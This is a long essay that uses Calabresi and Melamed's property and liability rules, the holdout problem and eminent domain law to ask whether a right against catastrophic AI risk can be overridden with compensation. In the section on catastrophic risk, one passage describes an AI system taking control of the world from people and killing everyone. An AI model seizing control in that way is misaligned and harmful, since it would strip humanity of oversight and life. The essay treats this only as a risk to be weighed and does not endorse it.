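# Property rules, liability rules and the holdout problem: can a right against catastrophic AI risk be overridden with compensation?

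## What does it mean to protect a right by consent or by compensation?

Property rules and liability rules are two ways a legal system can protect a right. Under a property rule, nobody may take what the right covers unless its holder agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without the holder's consent, provided they pay an amount set by a court or another arm of the state. A homeowner who turns down a neighbour's offer relies on a property rule. A pedestrian who collects damages for a broken leg relies on a liability rule, since she is compensated for an injury she never agreed to. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) introduced both terms in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Kennedy and Fisher (2006) count the article among the most influential legal essays of the twentieth century in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*.

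Whether a right is protected by consent or by compensation matters in the ethics of risk. Most people think it is wrong to put someone in serious danger without asking. But some projects endanger everyone at once, and a number of researchers believe that building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one of them. If such a project needs each person's permission, a single refusal can stop it, but if it doesn't, it is not obvious what remains of the right not to be endangered.

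### The individual veto

The right to refuse causes little trouble of this kind in medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement gives a single non-expert, the patient, a veto over some interventions, even against the will of many expert physicians. But a patient who refuses an operation is mostly deciding about her own body. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between applying the requirement in medicine and in engineering, because medical practice typically involves one patient.

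In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) considers the view that people may impose a risk on others only if everyone concerned actually consents. You could then forbid me to drive in your town, since my driving slightly raises your chance of dying in an accident, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, since the smoke slightly raises my chance of falling ill. We would all block one another, and the result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* makes the same argument with the example of a factory, where a handful of neighbours could keep out an industry that everybody else needs.

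One reply is to ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions, rather than what they do agree to. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people decide differently when outcomes are uncertain. Some look to the average result and others to the worst one, and nobody has shown that they would agree on a single rule for imposing risks.

In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applied the problem to AI in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% probability of a crash that kills the passenger, two members of his family and the driver. Any sane passenger would decline, but the driver did at least ask. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none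 of the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, he was risking. The comparison holds up well on the matter of permission, though it is loose in places, as Häggström grants: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, and a new model may do much more good than saving five minutes.

Häggström argues against requiring Altman to get consent from all eight billion people, because giving everyone a veto would amount to prohibiting projects that affect many people and would halt the technological progress behind much of today's wealth. A weaker requirement would expose some citizens to the risk without their agreement, and he cites Hansson's objection that such a procedure cannot count as informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He concludes that the medical notion of informed consent fits badly here and that AI companies instead need democratically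 legitimate collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject. He thinks neither condition is currently met.

With collective consent, the companies would not have to ask eight billion people individually. But it would not preserve each person's right to refuse, because outvoted people would still face the risk, as would people in countries that held no vote. The same dispute has gone on for years over solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which Häggström considers perhaps the closest analogy to advanced AI. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, complained that researchers who wrote about public participation had paid little attention to consent itself. More recently, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, have argued that consent to geoengineering is not absolute and that others can override it.

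Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie moral right (one that stands unless something outweighs it) not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others. He calls the question of when this right can be overridden the exemption problem. If a risk is permissible whenever the total benefits outweigh it, one person may be put in danger for another's gain, which the right was meant to prevent. If the benefit must instead go to the person at risk, car traffic has to stop, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from most of the strangers who drive there. After several attempts, Hansson tentatively proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

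That makes driving permissible again. It also removes the exposed person's veto, because someone else now has to judge whether the system is equitable and whether she benefits on balance. In law, an outside judgement of what a person's right is worth to her is also the defining feature of a liability rule.

### Who holds a right, and what protects it

Calabresi and Melamed argue that when interests conflict, the state must decide which side prevails before any question of consent or payment arises. It has to choose, for example, between the person who wants to make noise and the one who wants silence, or between the factory that pollutes and the neighbour who breathes the air. They call what the winning side holds an entitlement. Without such a decision, the stronger party wins. In their example, a small man named Taney owns a cabbage patch and a bigger man named Marshall wants a cabbage,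 which Marshall will get unless the state steps in.

A state that does nothing also favours one side. If it leaves the victim of a car accident to bear the losses, it has in effect entitled the driver to be free of liability, and it will defend that entitlement if the victim's friends try to collect from him by force. By the same reasoning, a state with no rule on whether a company may expose the public to some new danger has already given the entitlement to the company. The debate over AI risk therefore starts with one side already holding a right.

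Once the state has decided who holds an entitlement, it chooses how to protect it. Under a property rule, the state does not decide what the entitlement is worth. The holder names the price and may refuse every offer. Under a liability rule, the state also sets the value, and the holder must accept it even if he would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even when the holder wants to make it. For instance, nobody may sell himself into slavery, even if he and the buyer both agree.

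The same thing can fall under all three rules. If Marshall wants to buy Taney's house, he needs Taney's agreement (a property rule). If the government wants the site, it can use eminent domain, its power to take property for public use and pay for it (a liability rule). If Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent, he cannot make a valid sale (an inalienability rule). Calabresi and Melamed add in a footnote that a society that forbids people to sell a kidney will probably still compensate a man whose kidney is destroyed in a car accident. A full description of someone's right to her house, her kidney or her safety therefore has to include against whom she holds it, in what situation, and what happens when someone infringes it.

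A pollution case with one factory and one resident shows how the two choices combine. If we leave inalienability aside, either the resident or the factory holds the entitlement, and either consent or compensation protects it, which makes four rules.

| Rule | Who holds the entitlement | What protects it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Resident | Consent (property rule) | The factory may pollute only if the resident agrees; otherwise a court orders it to stop. |
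| Two | Resident | Payment (liability rule) | The factory may pollute without asking, but owes the resident damages that a court sets. |
| Three | Factory | Consent (property rule) | The factory may pollute freely, and the resident can end it only at a price the owner accepts. |
| Four | Factory | Payment (liability rule) | The resident may make the factory stop, but owes the owner a sum that the state sets. |

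Courts had long used three of these rules. Calabresi and Melamed cite a 1948 Michigan judgment that forbade a woman to raise dogs in a residential neighbourhood (rule one), a 1970 New York case in which a cement company could avoid a court order by paying its neighbours permanent damages (rule two), and a 1935 New Jersey case in which neighbours could not stop the noise and smells of a sanatorium (rule three). Much of the article's reputation comes from the discovery of rule four, which was missing from the casebooks. Kennedy and Fisher relate that the Arizona supreme court independently reached the same rule at almost the same time. A developer had built a retirement community next to a cattle feedlot and then wanted the feedlot gone. The court ordered the feedlot to close and the developer to pay a reasonable part of the cost of closing or moving it.

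Suppose the factory is an AI company and the resident is the public. Rule one then gives each person a veto, while rule two lets the company proceed if it pays compensation. Under rule three the public can stop the company only by buying it off, and under rule four the public can stop it by covering its loss. Only rule one, rule two or a mixture of them protects people's right against the company. The dilemma in Hansson and Häggström seems to cover every option largely because it compares rule one with having no say. Rule two also gives people no say, but it entitles them to compensation.

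Calabresi and Melamed developed the scheme for cases involving neighbours, motorists and thieves, and warned that any such model shows only one side of its subject. They focused mainly on economic efficiency, then on the distribution of wealth, and found it hard to state what else "justice" might add. Someone who thinks consent matters for its own sake can still use the four rules, but will want different reasons for choosing among them.

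### Why accident law does without consent

Rule two governs most ordinary risks of bodily injury. In Kennedy and Fisher's summary, a pedestrian is entitled to her bodily integrity, but a driver may override that entitlement by running her over negligently, though not deliberately, as long as he pays the damages a court sets. This accurately describes how accident law distributes power between them, even though it sounds monstrous.

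Calabresi and Melamed imagine that people held a property entitlement against accidental injury. Anyone whose activity might injure others would have to buy the right to do so from every potential victim in advance. A motorist does not know whether he will hit anyone, or whom, so he would have to reach an agreement with everybody he might pass. The costs of finding people, bargaining with them, learning what they want and enforcing the agreement are called transaction costs, and here they would rule out many worthwhile activities. Bargaining after the accident would not solve the problem, because a man who has lost his leg can very plausibly say that he would never have sold it at the price offered. A court therefore decides how much compensation he is owed.

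Under this argument, the victim's consent still matters but is too difficult to obtain, so the argument weakens where consent is easier to obtain. A thief knows what he means to take and from whom, and could have made an offer, so the law does more than charge him the market value of what he stole. If it charged only that, Calabresi and Melamed point out, any thief could turn a property rule into a liability rule whenever he liked, and criminal punishment exists partly to prevent that.

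Even when transaction costs are low, the law does not always let the holder of a right decide whether to give it up. A lawnmower maker deals directly with the buyer and could easily offer a discount to anyone who waives the right to sue over an injury, but legislators and courts often forbid that bargain.

An AI company falls between the motorist and the thief. Unlike the motorist, it chooses when to train or release a particular model and, if the danger is global, knows that everyone is exposed. But unlike the thief, it could not negotiate with everyone it puts at risk. Calabresi and Melamed place industrial polluters in the same middle position. A polluter knows what it will do and often whom it will hurt, but a bargain with thousands of people can fail because some of them hold out, as when a town tries to buy land for a park from a thousand owners. For such cases they lean towards a liability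 rule because it at least tests whether the activity is worth more than the damage it does. That test requires that someone can measure the damage and that someone is left to pay for it, and a catastrophe might not meet these conditions.

### Harm and exposure

The imaginary market in arms and legs treats two different goods as one, as Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge in another footnote. Before the accident, the motorist would be buying a chance of taking a leg, but if things go badly he ends up with the leg itself. Suppose a man asks $1,000 to accept one chance in 1,000 of losing his leg. If only the odds mattered, he would ask $100,000 for one chance in ten and $1,000,000 to sell the leg to someone who needs it for a transplant. Calabresi and Melamed expect that he may well ask for more in both cases. His price for the small chance reflects how he feels about gambling as well as how he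 feels about his leg, so nobody can work out the value of the leg by scaling up that price.

The same difference separates a claim not to be harmed from a claim not to be exposed to risk, or risk entitlement. The first is violated only if the harm occurs, while the second is violated when someone imposes the risk, even if no harm follows. An example from Hansson, designed for another purpose, shows how much the two can differ. A thousand people come into contact with a chemical that raises the incidence of leukaemia among them from 1.0% to 1.5%. About fifteen fall ill, of whom about ten would have fallen ill anyway, and no doctor can tell which ten. The chemical has therefore harmed about five people, none of whom can prove it, although all thousand can prove that they were exposed.

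Everyone can also be exposed to a risk without anyone being harmed. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but the last sentence of the written report, which Häggström quotes, still called further work on the question "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and nobody suffered that harm. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so in one sense there was never a danger, but those in charge did not know that when they gave the order. If the public had a complaint, it was about a gamble taken on its behalf with the knowledge then available. Unlike a claim against harm, a risk entitlement allows for such a complaint.

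It is much harder to say how small a risk can be and still violate the entitlement. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether a slight probability of violating someone's rights already violates them. If it does, nobody may drive. A threshold below which the right lapses would avoid this result, but Hansson, following Nozick, finds no way to derive one from a theory of rights, because a tradition that forbids stealing even a penny recognises no harm too small to count. Philosophers have written a good deal on the question since, and Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites articles from Schroeder's "Rights Against Risks" (1986) to Oberdiek's "Towards a Right Against Risking" (2009). Extreme cases can be settled without a theory. Häggström would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation, because crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off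 a chain of events that changes world history. The right at issue is a right against serious risks, but how large a risk must be to violate it remains unsettled.

A claim against being harmed differs from a claim against being exposed to risk, so "compensation" can mean two things. The company can pay damages for the harm, which it owes only if a disaster happens. It can also pay people in advance for exposing them to the risk, and it owes that payment even if nothing ever goes wrong. Consent to a risk is likewise different from consent to the harm. A passenger who agrees to a fast drive has not agreed to be injured.

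These differences become very large with catastrophic AI risk, a term that covers two kinds of outcome. In a survivable disaster, AI contributes to an enormous loss of life, but a society with courts, heirs and company assets survives. As Häggström describes it, the first version of OpenAI's safety framework tested models for abilities that could lead to such a disaster, including breaking into computer systems and helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In human extinction, Häggström's main concern, an AI system takes control of the world away from people and eventually kills everyone. No claimant, court or defendant survives.

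An expected death toll doesn't show whether anyone would be left to compensate. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected toll of 8,000, which he calls a lot of corpses for one technical product. An accident that reliably killed 8,000 people would have the same expected toll, but it would leave relatives to sue and a company to pay them. The extinction gamble would probably kill no one, but if it went wrong, nobody would survive to sue or pay. Häggström declines to rest a prohibition on the calculation alone, because decision theorists have never settled whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss.

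People also differ in how much of this risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would not halt AI development over a probability of extinction below 2%, because AI might help against other threats to humanity. He calls this his Faust parameter. Häggström does not state his own, but says it is far below the actual risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Others dispute that estimate. He adds that it makes no sense to apply the 2% to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of survival would fall below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

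If imposing a risk requires everyone's consent, the limit is set by whichever of the world's eight billion people would accept the least risk, not by Aaronson's figure or the average. Some people would accept none. A liability rule removes their power to decide and offers them money, either for a harm that might leave no one to collect it or for an exposure that many of them would not have agreed to sell. Can anything other than a requirement of consent protect a right against exposure to catastrophic AI risk?

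## Why can one refusal block a project that would benefit everyone?

Requiring consent can stop a project even when everyone would gain from it. Calabresi and Melamed explain how with an invented tract of land called Guidacres, where 1,000 people each own an identical parcel. The 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each for a park there, or $10 million in total. Each owner values his parcel at $8,000, or $8 million for the whole tract. If the town bought every parcel for $9,000, the owners as a group and the citizens as a group would each gain $1 million.

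The sale may still fall through. Suppose the park needs every parcel, and 750 owners ask for $8,000 each. Their land costs $6 million, which leaves $4 million for the other 250 owners, or $16,000 each. If they each ask for more than that, the land costs more than the park is worth and the town gives up.

A single owner can do as much damage if he is the last to sell. Once the other 999 have sold at $8,000, the town has spent $7,992,000, and he can ask for up to $2,008,000 without pushing the total above $10 million. That is 251 times what the parcel is worth to him, although his land is no better than anyone else's.

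### Why it pays to wait

An owner can ask for far more than $8,000 because nobody else can see what the land is worth to him. Calabresi and Melamed point out that owners have a reason to hide their valuations, since each hopes for a share of the extra $2 million he guesses the town would pay. A citizen who values the park at $100 may also bluff, claiming that it is worth $50 to him, or nothing, in the hope that others will cover the price.

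It can be expensive to get people to say honestly what something is worth to them. In one version of the example, it costs $1 million to keep out citizens who won't pay, and another $500,000 in advertising and cocktail parties to convince the owners that no sale will happen unless they reveal their true valuations. The park still goes ahead, but these costs use up three-quarters of the gain.

Hidden valuations are only part of the explanation. Miceli and Segerson (2011) write in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* that economists and lawyers have never agreed on what causes the problem. Richard Posner blames monopoly power and high transaction costs, Robert Cooter stresses the advantage of selling last, and Michael Heller stresses the number of people who must agree. Miceli and Segerson use a model that leaves out most of these complications. Everyone knows what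 everyone else's land is worth, and the buyer negotiates with the owners one at a time in a fixed order. Each deal splits the gain equally between the buyer and that owner. Every sale is final, so a buyer who fails to get the remaining parcels is stuck with the ones he has already bought.

*Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) gives an example in which two neighbours each value their land at $100,000. A developer would pay $250,000 for both parcels but nothing for one alone, so the project would create $50,000 of value. In Miceli and Segerson's model, we work backwards from the last deal. Once the developer owns the first parcel, which is useless to him on its own, the second is worth $250,000 to him and $100,000 to its owner, so they split the difference and agree on $175,000. The price he paid for the first parcel doesn't affect this deal because he can't recover it (a sunk cost).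 The developer foresees that the second parcel will cost him $175,000, so he can pay at most $75,000 for the first, but its owner won't accept less than $100,000. He therefore never makes an offer, and the project fails even though nobody has lied or refused anything.

The problem grows very quickly with the number of owners. Let V be the value of the finished project, n the number of parcels, R the lowest price each owner would accept, and v the value of a single parcel to the buyer if the project fails. The project is worth doing whenever V is greater than nR, but the buyer will start only if

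V ≥ nR + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(R − v).

The last bracket, R − v, is the gap between what a parcel is worth to its owner and what it is worth to a buyer who cannot complete the project. This gap is multiplied by 1 for two parcels, 4 for three and 11 for four. The multiplier keeps roughly doubling with each additional parcel, and for 1,000 parcels it has 302 digits. Suppose the town in the Guidacres example could resell an unwanted parcel for $7,999, one dollar less than it is worth to its owner. A total gain of $2 million would then be enough to get a project through negotiations with 20 owners but not with 21.

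If the town could resell every parcel for the full $8,000, the project would go ahead, but the last owner would get $1,008,000, the one before him $508,000 and the one before that $258,000, while the town would keep almost nothing. The $2,008,000 ceiling on the last owner's demand also assumes that the town could resell the first 999 parcels for $7,992,000. If those parcels were worthless without the last one, the town would do better to pay anything up to $10 million than to walk away.

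Miceli and Segerson offer a fairly simple remedy. The buyer can insist on a right to cancel earlier purchases, or can buy options to purchase the land later at a fixed price. He is then never stuck with useless parcels, and the last owner has no more leverage than the first. In Guidacres, the town and each of the 1,000 owners would get about $1,998 of the gain, at a price of about $9,998 a parcel. This assumes that the buyer knows the lowest price each owner would accept.

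Owners in this model cannot choose when to sell. An earlier model, in Miceli and Segerson's *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings* (2006), lets them either bargain at once or wait. Suppose the two neighbours and the developer are the same, but a single parcel is worth $80,000 both on the market and to the developer, and a delay costs him $10,000. The earlier model's formulas then give each owner the following prices.

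| | The other owner sells now | The other owner waits |
|---|---|---|
| This owner sells now | $116,667 | $105,000 |
| This owner waits | $130,000 | $113,333 |

Each owner does better by waiting, whatever the other does. So both wait, and each gets about $3,300 less than if both had sold at once. The developer loses about the same amount. If the delay cost more than roughly $36,700, an owner would no longer gain by being the only one to wait, and both would sell immediately. A developer who needs only one parcel doesn't have this problem, because waiting would only shrink the sum that the developer and the owner divide.

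Private developers often buy land through secret agents so that owners don't learn how large the project is or how much their own parcel matters. That may work for land, but nobody could obtain informed consent to a danger this way, because people have to know what they are agreeing to.

### Strategic holdouts and sincere refusers

The Guidacres owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, so one who turns down $10,000 is a strategic holdout, refusing only to get a higher price. A sincere refuser turns down the same offer because her land is worth more than $10,000 to her. Miceli and Segerson note that the legal economist Steven Shavell calls such owners "honest holdouts". A buyer who doesn't know their real prices can lose a project to them just as easily as to strategic holdouts.

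In 2006, Edith Macefield of Seattle turned down $750,000 for her house, and then a package worth $1 million, from developers who wanted the whole block for a shopping mall. She had nothing against the mall, but she was in her eighties and seems to have refused because she did not want to move. The developers built around her house on three sides, and she died at home in 2008.

A strategic holdout who asks for too much does harm, because he destroys a deal that would have made him and everyone else better off. Whether a sincere refusal does harm depends on the owner's price. Suppose that Taney, one of the Guidacres owners, really would not accept less than $12,000. If the town offers every owner $10,000, he refuses and the park is lost, even though it is worth more than the land. A better offer to Taney would save it. But if he would not leave for less than $3 million, the land is worth almost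 $11 million to its owners and the park only $10 million to the town, so his veto prevents a bad bargain.

An outsider who hears Taney ask for $12,000 can't tell whether he means it. Calabresi and Melamed observe that knowing several neighbours sold identical land for $10,000 doesn't help much, because Taney may be sentimentally attached to his. A strategic holdout can claim the same attachment, since the claim is easy to make and may raise his price. The outsider can't learn much from Taney's later behaviour either. If he eventually sells for $15,000, the lowest price he would have accepted may have been $14,000 or $8,000. If he never sells, he may have been sincere, or he may have misjudged how much the town would pay. Eminent domain avoids the question by making sincere owners and strategic holdouts alike sell, while some other schemes ask owners to price their own land beforehand or to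 decide by a group vote.

### Who holds out in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets each parcel's value to its owner, and so can tell who is bluffing. Winn and McCarter recruited 150 students at an American university for 135 negotiations over imaginary land. They called the parcels "inputs" and did not mention eminent domain, so that the students' feelings about property would not affect the result.

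In the basic version, a buyer faced two sellers, each of whom valued her parcel at between 50 and 100 points. The two parcels together were worth between 100 and 250 points to the buyer, and one alone was worth nothing. Everyone knew these ranges, but only their own exact value. In about a third of cases, it was better for the sellers to keep the land because it was worth more to them than to the buyer. The buyer could make private offers over up to five periods, and the sellers could only accept or reject them. Each period without agreement cost everyone 5% of their earnings. The buyer paid nothing unless both sellers agreed, so sunk costs could not cause the failures.

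Winn and McCarter then changed the rules in two ways. In one version, the buyer could turn to another seller, whose parcel was worth 80% as much to him as the original pair of parcels. In the other, he could force a sale for 40, 50 or 60 points. Both sides could spend points to influence that price, as parties to a real case spend money on lawyers and appraisers. Each version had 45 negotiations.

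| Version | Share of the available surplus lost | How often sellers refused a profitable offer | Largest source of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.8% | 22.6% | Delay |
| Forced sale | 19.4% | 4.3% | Spending to influence the price |
| Substitute parcel | 10.1% | 6.7% | Delay |

The surplus here is the value the participants could have had between them. The loss figures come from the published version of the study, *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017). The other results come from the working paper, where the loss figures differ by up to 1.4 percentage points.

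Allowing forced sales saved nothing overall. Buyers got the land much faster, but they and the sellers spent about three times as much on influencing the price as the theory predicted. Some buyers also took land that was worth more to its owners than to them. Having a substitute parcel available discouraged strategic refusals about as well as a forced sale did, and it nearly halved the loss of surplus.

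Much of the trouble came from buyers offering too little. In the basic version, 60% of their final offers were below the level that in theory maximizes a buyer's expected profit, by an average of 15.3 points. Sellers who refused a profitable offer turned down an average gain of 8.4 points. Of the 32 negotiations in which a sale would have created value, nine ended without one. In four of those nine, neither seller had been bluffing, and the sale failed because the offers were too low.

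Winn and McCarter call this buyer holdout. The label may be a little harsh, since a buyer who doesn't know the sellers' valuations might make a low offer out of caution. Either way, we can't infer from a failed deal that the owners were greedy.

Applying these results to Guidacres would be risky because the experiment had only two sellers. Winn and McCarter did not vary the number, but they cite an experiment by Cadigan and colleagues in which delays were longer and more deals failed when there were more sellers. In the earlier experiments they review, when the parties could negotiate over several periods, between zero and 41.4% of deals failed, with an average of 8.7%. Competition made a big difference there too, with all 64 groups reaching a deal when buyers needed only two of three parcels.

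### Land sales in Seattle and Cheshire

Cunningham (2013), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, looked for the effects of holdouts in Seattle's property sales records. He identified lots that developers had later combined into larger sites, and estimated that the developers paid 18% more for them than they otherwise would have. The estimate allowed for the features of each lot and its buildings, the neighbourhood and the year of sale. The premium was lower for parcels that made up a larger part of the site, as one would expect if the owner of a small lot can charge nearly as much for agreeing as the owner of a big one. There was also some evidence that parcels near the centre sold for more than those at the edge, which a developer may be able to leave out.

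If each Guidacres owner received 18% more than $8,000, the land would cost $9.44 million and the town could still build its park. But Cunningham studied only land assemblies that succeeded, so his estimate leaves out the projects that holdouts blocked. We also can't tell from the premium how many sellers were bluffing, because a developer also has to pay more to an owner who is sincerely attached to the land.

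The village of Cheshire, Ohio, looks like a counterexample to the holdout problem. Its 221 residents lived next to a large coal-fired power plant owned by American Electric Power (AEP). In 2001, new pollution-control equipment at the plant began to produce a bluish haze at ground level in some weather, and people complained of burning eyes and sores on their lips. AEP maintained that the emissions were within health standards. The residents' lawyers offered to sell, and in 2002 the company agreed to pay $20 million for property reportedly worth just under $6 million, according to edie's *US utility relocates local community following pollution incidents*. In return, the residents gave up their right to sue over later health problems.

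Parchomovsky and Siegelman (2004), in *Selling Mayberry*, combined an ethnographic study of the sale with economic theory to explain why the usual difficulties of bargaining with a group did not prevent it. They argue that the standard theory leaves out community, which affects how likely people are to hold out. The Guidacres example more or less treats the owners as 1,000 strangers, so it may exaggerate the risk of holdouts in a small place where people know one another.

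Parchomovsky and Siegelman also write that AEP acquired the village "in its entirety", which is not quite right. When AEP (2002) announced the final agreement, it said it was acquiring the majority of the parcels. About a dozen residents refused to sell, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company*.

The terms of the deal gave those residents little power over it. AEP did not negotiate with individual owners, and the residents and their lawyers worked out how to divide the money. The company also did not need every house. One of its executives said that once AEP was sure of enough land, the refusals did not affect the importance of the deal. Community ties may have helped persuade most people to join, but the Herald-Standard reported in *power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue* that the offer had set town leaders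 against the holdouts.

Beulah "Boots" Hern, aged 82, was one of those who refused. She was offered $242,000 for her riverfront property and wanted $1 million. "I just want what I think is fair," she told the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind* describes her on a ladder repainting her front door during the negotiations, which suggests that she meant to stay. But she did name a price. The house may have been worth $1 million to her, or she may have been willing to take half that. Her price may also have reflected what she thought the company owed her, which had little to do with either amount.

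### Asking eight billion people

About a dozen of 221 people refused, so Cheshire's sale would have failed if AEP had needed everyone's agreement. The chance of unanimity falls rapidly as a group grows. If each person independently refuses with probability q, all n people agree with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that each person refuses | Chance that all 1,000 agree | Chance that all eight billion agree |
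|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Effectively zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | About 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴ |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 0.03% |

A refusal rate of one in a million would rarely stop the town from acquiring Guidacres. Among eight billion people, the same rate means about 8,000 refusals, and the chance of none is practically zero. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

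People don't decide independently. Families, churches and political movements often agree or refuse together, which makes unanimity more likely than the formula implies for the same average rate of refusal. If all eight billion people always decided alike, a one-in-a-million chance of refusal would leave a 99.9999% chance that everybody agreed. But that result depends on there being no exceptions, because one person who refuses when the rest agree is enough to block consent. The formula also assumes that everyone can answer, which infants cannot, so in this respect it overstates the chance of unanimous consent.

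People who sincerely refuse can block consent to a risk that everyone would bear, even if nobody bluffs. Suppose options, cancellable contracts or some cleverer arrangement made every person on Earth state honestly what she would accept. No strategic holdouts would remain, and q would be the share of people for whom the risk really was worse than the payment. A higher payment would lower q, but not to zero if even one person would refuse to gamble with her children's lives at any price.

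A company whose project endangers the whole world also can't work around a person who refuses, because it can't leave her out of the risk or replace her with someone more willing. By contrast, the Seattle developers could build their mall around Macefield's house, AEP could leave a dozen people in their homes, and Winn and McCarter's buyers could turn to another seller.

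## What does eminent domain do to a refusal, and what does it leave unpaid?

Eminent domain turns an owner's refusal to sell into a dispute about the price. If the town in the Guidacres example had this power, it could make each of the 1,000 owners an offer and sue any who refused. A judge could then order the transfer and set the payment. Strategic holdouts and sincere refusers would both receive roughly the market value of their land.

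The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets government take private property only for "public use", and only if it pays "just compensation". State and local governments bring most eminent domain cases, and they can also delegate the power to private companies such as railways and electricity utilities. Eminent domain has come to play a part in the growth of AI through the utilities, because data centres need a great deal of electricity and the lines that carry it cross other people's land.

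### From offer to transfer

Meta is building a $50 billion data centre called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. As part of the work to supply it, the utility Entergy Louisiana plans a high-voltage line nearly 58 miles long and needs rights over 320 tracts of land. By November 2026 it had acquired rights over 41, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026), a report from the New Orleans public radio station WWNO. On 14 October the company sued over 14 tracts whose owners had turned it down (WWNO, *Entergy says Meta power lines serve ‘public purpose’*, 2026). The suit follows the usual American sequence for eminent domain.

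Entergy first needed a public purpose. For this it relies on the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, which it says certified the project as being in the public interest. Entergy says it then sent each owner a notice and an independent appraisal, and offered more than the appraised value. Most states require some such negotiation. When the owners did not accept, the company filed for condemnation, the legal act of taking, which Louisiana calls expropriation.

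Owners can fight a condemnation by arguing that it serves no public use, that the company lacks the legal authority or that it skipped a required step. If those arguments fail, owners can contest only the price, which the court sets. In Louisiana, Entergy must pay before it acquires the property.

Entergy would acquire a right to use a strip of each property. The owners would keep the land, but they could not put a house, barn, pond or well in the strip if it might interfere with the line. Entergy has also asked the court to make the owners reimburse its costs. If the court agreed, an owner who held out for a slightly higher price could end up worse off than one who had accepted the first offer. The suit was still undecided in November 2026, and Entergy had not disclosed the sums it offered.

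Skipping a step can delay a taking. *A Judge Questioned Alabama Power's Route Across a Shelby County Landowner's Property* (Energy News Beat, 2026) reviews the court papers from a case in which a judge temporarily barred Alabama Power from a man's land. The company had filed before he received its final offer, and the offer did not separately state how much value the rest of his land would lose. The judge also thought the owner was likely to succeed in challenging how the company had chosen its route. This did not settle whether Alabama Power could eventually take the strip of land.

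Most owners never go before a judge. Georgia Power told Hong (2026), in *‘My childhood home is being taken’*, that it had used eminent domain five times in the past year, in fewer than 1% of its land transactions and never on a home. Yet one of its planned lines would require levelling nearly 30 homes. "We don't have a choice in this," said Ansley Brown, whose mother owned one of them and later reached an agreement with the company. We can't infer much from the five cases about how many people sold willingly, because everyone who negotiated knew the company could take their property if the talks failed.

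English law reaches a similar result without a constitutional clause limiting the purposes of a taking. Parliament defines those purposes by statute instead. A council or other public body makes a compulsory purchase order, and the owners can object. The order takes effect only if a minister or someone acting for the minister confirms it, often after a public inquiry. Under official guidance, there should be a compelling case in the public interest. If the parties cannot agree on a price, a specialist tribunal sets it, sometimes after the land has changed hands.

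### How far "public use" stretches

In the nineteenth century, many American state courts asked whether the public would use the land, as it uses a road. This test was hard to apply because nobody could say how much of the public needed access, or at what price. A Nevada court also pointed out in 1876 that the public uses hotels as much as railways, so the test would allow a state to condemn land for a hotel. Judges gradually replaced the public use test with a much looser test of public purpose.

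In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the US Supreme Court approved a plan to clear and rebuild a part of Washington, D.C., where 5,000 people lived and most of the housing was beyond repair. One owner objected that his department store was in good condition and that the land would go to private developers. The Court answered that planners could treat the area as a whole and use private companies to rebuild it. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Court went further and let Hawaii force landlords to sell land to their own tenants to break up concentrated ownership. It reasoned that only the purpose of the taking mattered, whoever ended up with the land.

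The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, a Connecticut city of just under 24,000 people, had lost a naval research centre that employed more than 1,500. When the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million laboratory beside the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, the city planned to rebuild 90 acres around it with a hotel, offices, shops and new housing. Its development agent bought most of the land by agreement, but nine owners refused to sell their 15 properties. Susette Kelo prized her house for its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery was born in hers in 1918 and had never lived anywhere else. Nobody claimed the houses were in poor condition.

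The Court ruled 5–4 for the city. A state may not take property from one private person just to give it to another, even if it pays, but the majority held that economic development was a public purpose and that New London had a carefully considered plan for it. The owners had asked the Court to require reasonable certainty that the promised benefits would follow. The majority refused, reasoning that builders need to know who owns the land before they start and that judges should not second-guess a city's economic forecasts. It quoted Justice Anthony Kennedy's remark that the Takings Clause largely allows government "to do what it wants so long as it pays the charge", which is a fair description of a liability rule.

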